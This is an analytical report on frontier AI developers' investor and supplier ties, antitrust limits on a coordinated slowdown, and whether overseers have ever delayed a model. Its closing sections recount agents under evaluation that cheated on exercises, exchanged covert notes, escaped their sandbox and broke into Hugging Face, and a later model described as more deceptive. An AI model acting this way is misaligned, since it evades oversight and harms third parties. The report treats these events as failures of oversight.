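The shares give Broadcom almost no power. They carry no vote and amount to less than 0.1% of Anthropic, which was worth about $1.5 trillion at the flotation price. The lease gives Broadcom much more power. If Anthropic defaults on certain obligations, a large part of the remaining rent could fall due at once, when its ability to pay with notes would be limited. Anthropic has also had to put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. It acknowledges "potential conflicts of interest" that could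 affect its access to computing.

Broadcom therefore has no say over whether Anthropic releases a model. But Anthropic has to consider the lease when it decides how much cash to keep, which chips to design its models for and how quickly it can afford to grow. The other ties affect different decisions:

| Backer and developer | Votes | Other sources of power | Decisions it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
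| Microsoft, OpenAI | Can help remove a few directors | Licence to models and products until 2032; share of revenue; cloud contracts | Who can use OpenAI's models; where it buys computing |
| SoftBank, OpenAI | Can help remove a few directors | Conditions on its earlier funding | Legal form |
| Amazon, Anthropic | None on general matters | Minimum spending; staged funding; sales of Claude | Which chips and cloud to use; how fast to expand |
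| Google, Anthropic | None on general matters | Minimum spending; revenue targets; sales of Claude | Whether to give up revenue by delaying a model |
| Broadcom, Anthropic | None on general matters | Chip lease; credit; terms on default | How much cash to keep; which chips to use |
| Alphabet, Google DeepMind | All | Full ownership | Any |

### When suppliers fund their customers

Analysts use the term "circular finance" for arrangements like Broadcom's, in which a supplier funds a customer that spends the money with the supplier. Nvidia invests in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and both use its chips. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic starts using AMD's chips. In its deal with OpenAI, AMD instead offers its own shares. OpenAI can earn up to 160 million of them, about a tenth of the company, partly by installing AMD's chips.

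Car makers lend to their buyers, and a supplier that believes in its customer may be its most willing lender, so this arrangement is not inherently suspicious. But if demand for AI disappoints, a company like Broadcom could lose its best customer, the money it lent and the value of its shares at the same time. The Bank of England warned in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread.

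The complaint about opacity seems justified. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found eighteen ties between Anthropic and companies that supply it, invest in it or host its computing. Anthropic and the partner each named the other in only four of these. For example, the prospectus did not name the cloud company Akamai, to which Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion.

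Circular finance also makes it harder for a developer to slow down on its own. Suppliers and their lenders have already borrowed and built on the assumption that the developer will keep growing. Robert Leitao, a banker at Rothschild & Co, told Reuters that the financing had become "quite a concentrated bet" on the revenue of two companies. Lenders are growing more nervous, according to *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026). They could see a pause for safety as the start of a default.

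### What competition authorities found

In January 2024, America's Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles competition and consumer protection, began studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Together, these had involved more than $20 billion of investment. The FTC used a legal power that lets it demand documents for research without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked the five companies about the contracts and how the partnerships affected product releases and oversight.

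The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that the cloud companies had gained large rights to equity and revenue, and some rights to be consulted, to exercise control and to demand exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud services, according to Tech Monitor, and got discounted computing in return. The staff worried that the partnerships could make it costly for developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers.

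The study confirms that these contracts could give investors power beyond their votes, but it is weak evidence of how investors used that power. The public version has redactions, and the staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the FTC's chairman days later, objected that the study was too quick and narrow to support broad conclusions.

The FTC does not appear to have acted against the partnerships since. In 2026 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, but about safety incidents and harm to consumers (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC during the study, said in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

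Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked only whether the partnerships counted as mergers it could review. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy but not dictate it. More than 25% of the votes is normally enough. A smaller stake can be enough if the investor has other sources of influence, such as board seats or an important supply contract.

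The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. Microsoft had gained this influence in 2019 and had not gained control since, so there was no new merger to review. The CMA acknowledged that the decision was not straightforward. OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft for computing, which counted against a finding of control.

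In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) dropped its inquiry into Amazon because Anthropic's British business was too small for the CMA to have jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. That November it found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic.

These decisions predate Google's revenue targets and Amazon's staged funding, both from 2026. Since the decisions, Britain has raised its main size threshold from £70 million to £100 million of British turnover, but Anthropic has grown far more. Anthropic would exceed the threshold if Britain accounted for only half a per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The CMA would still need to find that a new deal had given an investor more influence than before.

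### What developers can refuse

Frontier developers also have a good deal of bargaining power. OpenAI once relied on Microsoft as its only cloud provider and dominant investor, but by April 2026 it had got Microsoft to give up almost all of its exclusivity. OpenAI could do this because Amazon, SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and others wanted OpenAI's business or shares.

Anthropic started with more choice of suppliers. It rents computing from several companies, and it said in its 2026 funding announcement that Claude was the first frontier model on all three of the largest cloud platforms. Amazon is still its main cloud provider, and moving a huge training run to different chips takes time and skilled engineers. But a supplier that treats Anthropic badly still risks losing future orders to a rival.

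Strong revenue also helps developers. In an interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), the chip analyst Dylan Patel argues that the two companies earn more from each unit of computing than other buyers and can therefore outbid them for it. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, thinks a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on Anthropic's growth. This doesn't necessarily contradict the reports of nervous lenders, who may still be willing to lend.

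Suppliers also need the developers. Broadcom expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027. Amazon's private investments gained $62.9 billion in value between January and September 2026, mainly because of its Anthropic shares, so cutting off Anthropic's computing in a dispute would be expensive for Amazon.

Investors also can't stop the people who build the models from leaving. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had raised about $1.5 billion, and paid the company a reported $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection's investors kept their shares in a company that had lost its founders and most of its researchers. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI a few years earlier. An investor who pushes a developer's leaders too hard could end up in the same position as Inflection's shareholders.

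In at least one public case, a developer held its position in a dispute that some of its investors wanted to defuse. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Reuters reported in March that some investors were urging Anthropic to ease tensions. Anthropic went to court instead of dropping its restrictions. The dispute put its government contracts at risk, but not its supply of chips.

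Zinner rightly points out that suppliers' contractual rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But such pressure would mostly happen in private, and a company may avoid doing things it expects a supplier to object to.

### Could Anthropic afford to wait?

Anthropic's finances give a rough idea of how cautious it can be. Suppose it finds its next model too dangerous to release and holds it back for six months.

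About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from the flotation and the private sale, which alone could cover those commitments. It would still have wages and other costs to pay, but it would also keep earning revenue from its older models. Google might defer some or all of its remaining $10 billion, which would be unwelcome but not ruinous. So Anthropic can probably afford the delay, and the flotation has made it less dependent on its suppliers' credit.

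A longer slowdown would be much harder. Anthropic's commitments come to roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about twenty years of revenue at its average rate for the first nine months of 2026. It may not have to pay the full amount, since some agreements are conditional or allow cancellation. Its revenue is growing very fast, but it has to keep growing for Anthropic to afford these commitments. So although Anthropic's directors are free to delay a model, they have much less freedom to keep the company small.

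## How far the developers depend on one another

Several of the companies that Anthropic has promised to pay, including Google and SpaceX, are also its competitors. If ties like these mean the frontier developers don't really compete, competition can't do much to keep them honest. Many people have the opposite worry, that the developers compete too hard to agree on basic precautions.

### A different leader in each market

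A market is concentrated when a few companies make most of the sales. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each company's percentage share and adds the squares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. Under guidelines from 2023, American regulators call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. They presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points.

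Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spend on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The squares of these shares add up to 2,770. The remaining 12% could add at most 144, if a single company had all of it. So this market is highly concentrated, and a merger of Google and Anthropic would raise the total by 1,680.

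Different companies lead in different markets. OpenAI's ChatGPT gets by far the most visits of any chatbot site, according to the web analytics firm Similarweb. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns more of the world's AI chips than any other company.

| Market | Largest shares | Index | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on access to models | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 to 2,914 | Late 2025, Menlo Ventures |
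| Visits to chatbot sites | ChatGPT about 65%, Gemini 22%, Claude 2% | About 4,700 | January 2026, Similarweb |
| Annualised revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic only | OpenAI about 69%, Anthropic 31% | About 5,700 | End of 2025, company statements and press reports |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Google about 25% | 2,500 at most | End of 2025, Epoch AI |

The revenue row is the least useful because it omits Google and Meta, which don't report what their models earn. OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the computing row, which counts owners, because they rent most of the enormous amount of computing they use. Spending figures also omit people who download a free Chinese model and run it themselves.

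All these numbers are about a year old, and the industry changes quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and averaged about $44 billion over the first nine months of 2026. By September, Karpf (2026) was describing Anthropic, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, as the company winning the AI race.

Such rapid changes are good evidence of rivalry, because a company doesn't lose customers that fast unless its competitors are trying to win them. ChatGPT had about 87% of chatbot visits a year before Similarweb's count, and OpenAI had half of business spending in 2023, when Anthropic had 12%. But the rivalry may not last. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a study by the think tank RAND that found the market has some features of a natural monopoly, where one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply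 than several.

### What Google's stake in Anthropic changes

Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic after the flotation. If Google wins a customer worth $100 in profit from Anthropic, it earns the $100, but its share of Anthropic's profits falls by $13.40, so it is $86.60 better off. If it wins the same customer from OpenAI, it is $100 better off. In general, a company that owns a fraction s of a rival loses s dollars for every dollar of profit it takes from that rival.

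Google therefore still has a strong reason to compete with Anthropic, but a slightly stronger one to compete with OpenAI. Anthropic owns no part of Google, so its own reasons to compete are unchanged.

Google's other dealings with Anthropic probably matter more than its shares in the company. Google earns money when Anthropic rents computing from it and when Google's cloud customers buy Claude, and a customer who moves to Gemini may reduce both sources of income. But Anthropic owes Google a large minimum payment, so a lost customer reduces the rent only if Anthropic would have bought more than the minimum. It is also unclear whether the people who set Gemini's prices take Anthropic into account.

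Economists include such stakes in a modified version of the concentration index. When the stake carries no control, the formula adds the size of the stake × the owner's market share × the rival's market share. With Menlo's figures for business spending, that is 0.134 × 21 × 40, or about 113 points. A full merger would add about fifteen times as much, because each side would then take full account of the other's profits. Among chatbot visits, where Claude's share is small, the stake adds only about 6 points.

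### Investors who own several rivals

Common ownership, where one investor holds stakes in competing firms, could have a similar effect. If two companies split a market equally, the index is 5,000. But if the same investors owned both in the same proportions, and the managers served only those investors, neither company would gain by taking customers from the other. The modified index would then be 10,000, as in a monopoly.

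Economists disagree about whether managers behave this way. The best-known evidence comes from American airlines, in which large fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard hold overlapping stakes. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu reported in 2018 that common ownership had raised ticket prices by about 3% to 7% on the average route. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reanalysed the airline data and found no such effect. They traced the earlier result largely to the airlines' market shares, which are part of the modified index and can move with prices for many reasons unrelated to common ownership. Another team tested the theory on breakfast cereal and found that a model in which companies ignore their shareholders' other holdings explained prices better.

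The theory also requires that investors have some way to influence managers, which makes it hard to apply to frontier developers, where outside investors have so little voting power. This difficulty applies to BlackRock and Vanguard, which own parts of Alphabet and Meta, and to Amazon and Nvidia, which have both invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's stake in Anthropic is a more plausible concern, because Google itself decides how hard Gemini competes.

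### Computing from a competitor

All the developers depend on the same few suppliers. According to Felstead, the Taiwanese company TSMC has a near monopoly in advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML has an even firmer one in the machines that make them. A shortage at either company would affect every developer, but it wouldn't give one developer power over another.

Developers that rent computing from a rival depend on that rival. Google supplies computing to three of its main American competitors. Anthropic rents from both Google and SpaceX, OpenAI added Google's cloud in 2025, and Meta reportedly agreed that year to spend more than $10 billion with Google over six years.

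These leases let developers expand faster than they could by building data centres, so they may well increase competition in the short run. But some of what Anthropic pays SpaceX can go towards training xAI's next model. From early 2027, Musk could also cancel the SpaceX leases before Anthropic had replaced the capacity. SpaceX would lose a great deal of rent by cancelling, but its competing model gives it a motive to do so that an ordinary landlord lacks.

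### Boards and staff

In the United States, the Clayton Act of 1914 bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, unless the companies are small or compete for very little business. The government doesn't have to show that the arrangement, known as an interlocking board, did any harm. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left OpenAI's board in March 2023 because of possible conflicts with other AI investments. He had co-founded Inflection, another AI developer, in 2022.

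The ban doesn't clearly cover people who attend a board's meetings without voting, as Microsoft's observer at OpenAI did. It also doesn't cover people who move from one developer to another. Paul Christiano's posts at Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation, for example, aren't an interlock because he didn't hold them at the same time.

Researchers often move between developers, and California won't enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. In 2025 the venture firm SignalFire estimated that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Felstead cites a pay package of more than $200 million that Meta offered an Apple researcher.

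Employees who move between developers take ideas with them, and probably friendships too, so the developers are likely to know more about one another than most competitors do. But an offer of $200 million to hire another developer's researcher is strong evidence that the two companies are competing. Technology companies have colluded over staff before. In 2010 Google, Apple and four others settled a government case over promises not to recruit one another's employees.

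### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers' main joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, but Felstead's 2025 list of members doesn't include xAI. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 its members agreed to share information with one another. Very little is public about how the sharing works.

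In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Each could look for faults that the other's staff had missed. But they tested only models that were already on sale, so neither could warn the other about faults before they were released.

Neither arrangement looks like collusion. They also do little to slow the race, because no member has promised to wait for the others.

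### The calls to slow down

Dario Amodei asked for such a promise on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of AI agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could hijack computers across the whole internet.

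Amodei wanted to slow progress without stopping training, to give companies time to make each model safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now learn a lot from the models they have. In 2023, the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these risks from them. Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own, but limits on the pace of progress would need agreement among companies in democratic countries.

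Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, according to Huamani's Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Employees of several developers had already signed a statement in July about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting although both would prefer to cooperate. A company can pause alone for a while, as OpenAI did with its training after the Hugging Face attack. But no developer paused when tens of thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 asking every developer to do so for six months.

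Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI. This suggests that the competitive pressure is real and that the developers are not comfortable partners.

Karpf accepts that commercial incentives are driving a dangerous race, but doubts that the industry should police itself. A slowdown could suit Anthropic, since it would take effect while the company was ahead. This objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because an agreement between leading companies affects the ones behind them whatever its purpose.

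### What competition law allows

America's Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by showing that they meant well.

Most safety cooperation falls under the rule of reason. Developers can probably share test methods, warn one another about security incidents and examine one another's models, provided they leave out prices and launch plans. But if two developers agreed on a minimum price for their safest models, a court could still condemn the agreement as price fixing, even if their aim was to fund more safety research.

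An agreed slowdown is much riskier, because it looks like a limit on output. Felstead works through four kinds of pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers stop work on a model, and on similar ones, when it fails a test for dangerous abilities:

| Kind of pause | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
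| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails | High; a court might treat it as illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs separately with one auditor, who tells them all when to pause | Considerable, but easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | A law orders the pause | None, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy |

The features that would make a pause work could also expose developers to legal trouble. Rivals will trust a promise more if it is written down and backed by inspections and penalties for cheating, but these features also make it easier for a prosecutor to prove that an agreement exists. OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival that gets close to AGI has the same difficulty. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it could hardly assist the rival without the rival's agreement.

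Precedent gives developers little reason to hope that a court would consider the danger. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation even if they expect to win.

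On 18 September, four subscribers to their chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. The subscribers are seeking triple damages and want to represent paying subscribers across the country, who they say would get less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for rules.

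Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports and have no internal documents. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. This evidence seems thin, because saying in public that everyone should slow down isn't the same as agreeing to do it, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors doesn't prove an agreement. The plaintiffs' better evidence is the joint work with Anthropic and Google that OpenAI has confirmed, but the case would depend on what the companies worked on.

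The plaintiffs also use Amodei's caution against Anthropic. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which the plaintiffs present as proof that the companies knew the risk. If that argument succeeds, companies will learn not to ask for such waivers.

### A waiver, guidance or a law

Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without an antitrust exemption. Miller, a competition lawyer, agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, one statute limits damages to the actual harm for companies that register their joint research with the government. This would help with shared testing, but probably not with a promise to hold back products.

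Some senators had already tried to create a narrower antitrust exemption. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bipartisan July bill from Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would protect developers that share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. These proposals wouldn't settle the argument about pacing, because sharing a warning about hackers is a much easier case than agreeing how fast to improve a product.

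The wider request for an antitrust exemption has met opposition. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' bid as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption as broad, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

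The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) consulted a group of competition experts in November. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special antitrust exemption, and one recalled that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Most would welcome guidance from regulators instead. Companies have had little guidance since the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The agencies opened an inquiry into replacing them in 2026.

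The experts' favourite tool was the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. Developers could, for example, describe a plan to share an auditor and get the department's answer before signing anything. A letter is a sensible first step because it covers one specific plan and the department can change its mind if the companies abuse it. But it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

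A law requiring every developer to slow down would remove the antitrust problem and bind companies that refused to join an agreement. Amodei's November plan for compulsory waits between models would work this way. Legislators and regulators would set the pace, which answers much of Karpf's objection, but Congress and the president would have to enact the plan, and they have so far declined to act.

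## Whether overseers have stopped or delayed a developer

Until a law regulates the pace of development, only a few people can delay a frontier developer, and most of them sit on its own boards and committees. The public record of them doing so is short and begins in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive and then had to take him back.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

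The board had full legal control of OpenAI, and investors had no votes on it. Three of its six members worked at the company: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, as Stokel-Walker recalls, but gave no examples.

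Much of what the board knew came from Altman's colleagues. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and had received inaccurate information from Altman about the company's safety processes.

The directors had warned almost nobody that they would dismiss Altman. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, heard minutes before the public did. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned, and Sutskever signed it too. The staff also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some investors explored suing the board.

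If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, the nonprofit might have kept control of a company with hardly any employees. On 21 November they agreed to take him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor became chairman.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required it to remove him. It attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety or the speed of development. Altman then rejoined the board.

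The review contradicts the common description of the dismissal as a failed attempt to put safety first. The directors' replacements commissioned that review and never published it in full, so it isn't conclusive. But the board was not trying to stop a particular model, and it made mistakes that another board could avoid, such as giving no convincing reason. Employees who would quit over the loss of their chief executive might well accept a two-month delay to a product. The case does show that a legal power to dismiss someone is of little use if the staff would rather leave with that person.

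### The committee's two requests

The best evidence that an overseer has delayed a frontier model is Zico Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He said that the Safety and Security Committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that management didn't resist. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee had asked for more information before its final review many other times, and waiting for the answer had delayed the model without a formal request.

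The mention of a final review suggests that the committee routinely examines important models without waiting for someone to raise an alarm. But Kolter didn't name the models, describe the dangers or say how long the delays lasted. The committee dates from 2024, so one or both requests could predate OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general.

The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that barely affect the business. A request for two more weeks of testing is useful, but it doesn't show what would happen if the committee wanted to hold back a major product for six months while a rival sold one.

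### The Trust and Claude Mythos

Less is publicly known about what Anthropic's Trust has done, apart from its appointments. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company didn't put it on general sale. It gave access to selected organisations, including large technology companies, so that they could repair their systems first.

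The Trust reportedly had a part in that decision, presumably by advising management or the directors it elects. It is unclear whether the trustees pushed for the restriction or agreed with a plan management already had.

The restriction cost Anthropic sales of its best model, but the company was short of computing power, which would have made a general launch difficult, and the partners were important customers. So Anthropic did hold back a dangerous model, but this is weak evidence that its overseers made it do so.

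### The attack on Hugging Face

The hardest test of oversight so far came from an evaluation rather than a release. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. AI agents running on those models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and data. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage.

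The trouble had begun two months earlier. The timeline below follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except for the contact of 17 July, which comes from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left one another notes on an internal server and used it to reach the internet | A team saw an agent using the notes, and some forbidden internet access |
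| 26 and 27 June | Gained an administrator's powers over the server | A security alert led staff to the hacking test; those on call advised that it need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, took the server offline and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 and 8 July | Found new ways to exchange notes and reach the internet | Hacking tests restarted on 7 July |
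| 10 to 13 July | Found exposed login details and broke into Hugging Face | No known response |
| 13 to 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research network | On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its data was safe |
| 19 to 21 July | – | An alert exposed the agents on 19 July; OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after |

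About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They copied some of Hugging Face's private code and obtained internal passwords. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Most of the agents had already got answers to their exercises by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it rejected answers found in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have earned them a better score.

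### Warnings that didn't reach the right people

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May a team saw both the notes and the internet access. On 27 June staff worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the server as a message board, but they let the test continue. On 5 July they found that someone had taken over the server. They rebuilt it, which cleared the message board only as a side effect.

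It is hard to argue that OpenAI simply failed to notice the second and third warnings. The staff who responded on 27 June knew about the message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the server failure eight days later didn't grasp that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the problem as a software security flaw, repaired it, told the software's maker and restarted the tests. Nobody seems to have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone were cooperating.

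OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. Still, the agents' reasoning was unusually frank. One agent called the activity "clearly unethical" and refused to join in, while others noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on.

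There is no public evidence that anyone told the Safety and Security Committee, the rest of the Foundation's board or the attorneys general about any of this before the attack. The committee first appears in the public account on 21 July, ten weeks after the agents began misbehaving, when OpenAI (2026) announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee".

OpenAI's safety staff were also in some disarray. The company's head of safety systems had announced their departure days before the attack. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The *OpenAI Report Card* counts the preparedness team as the fourth safety team OpenAI has dissolved in about two years.

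Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was the first outsider to make it public. It did so, and reported the attack to the police, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive then demanded that OpenAI release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

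OpenAI let in outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, and published its own report on the same day as theirs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives its period as 26 June to 13 July, although Forlini reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to 7 to 13 July. Either period leaves out the first warning in May and the week in which OpenAI failed to notice the attack. The investigation also focused on how the agents behaved, so although the public has an independent account of that, it still relies mostly on OpenAI for what the company's managers knew.

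OpenAI admits that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". When it published that account, it was still reviewing how its staff had handled those signals. California's lawsuit may reveal more.

### What OpenAI changed

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI isolated the experimental model and paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company moved staff to security and alignment work and disconnected more of its research systems from the internet.

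OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead at about 20%. That is substantial when computing is scarce, and OpenAI also admits to significant cost and delay in its research.

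Under the most relevant change, staff are expected to pause an activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had covered the alert of 27 June, the hacking test would probably have stopped two weeks before the break-in. The alert was genuine, but the staff on call judged that they could let the test run.

OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. In its August account, it didn't name these people or mention the committee in connection with them. Requiring OpenAI to tell the committee about every serious alert would take little effort and would fix the most obvious gap in the committee's oversight.

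### How long OpenAI waited

While OpenAI was still investigating the attack, it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI extended its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

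OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the public part of the delay lasted 27 days. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the Critical level and describes much stronger protections against misuse. The delay may have been long enough, because its purpose was to build safeguards. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that although OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or limiting some releases, neither was stopping.

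The next delay went further. OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model was more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive than earlier models.

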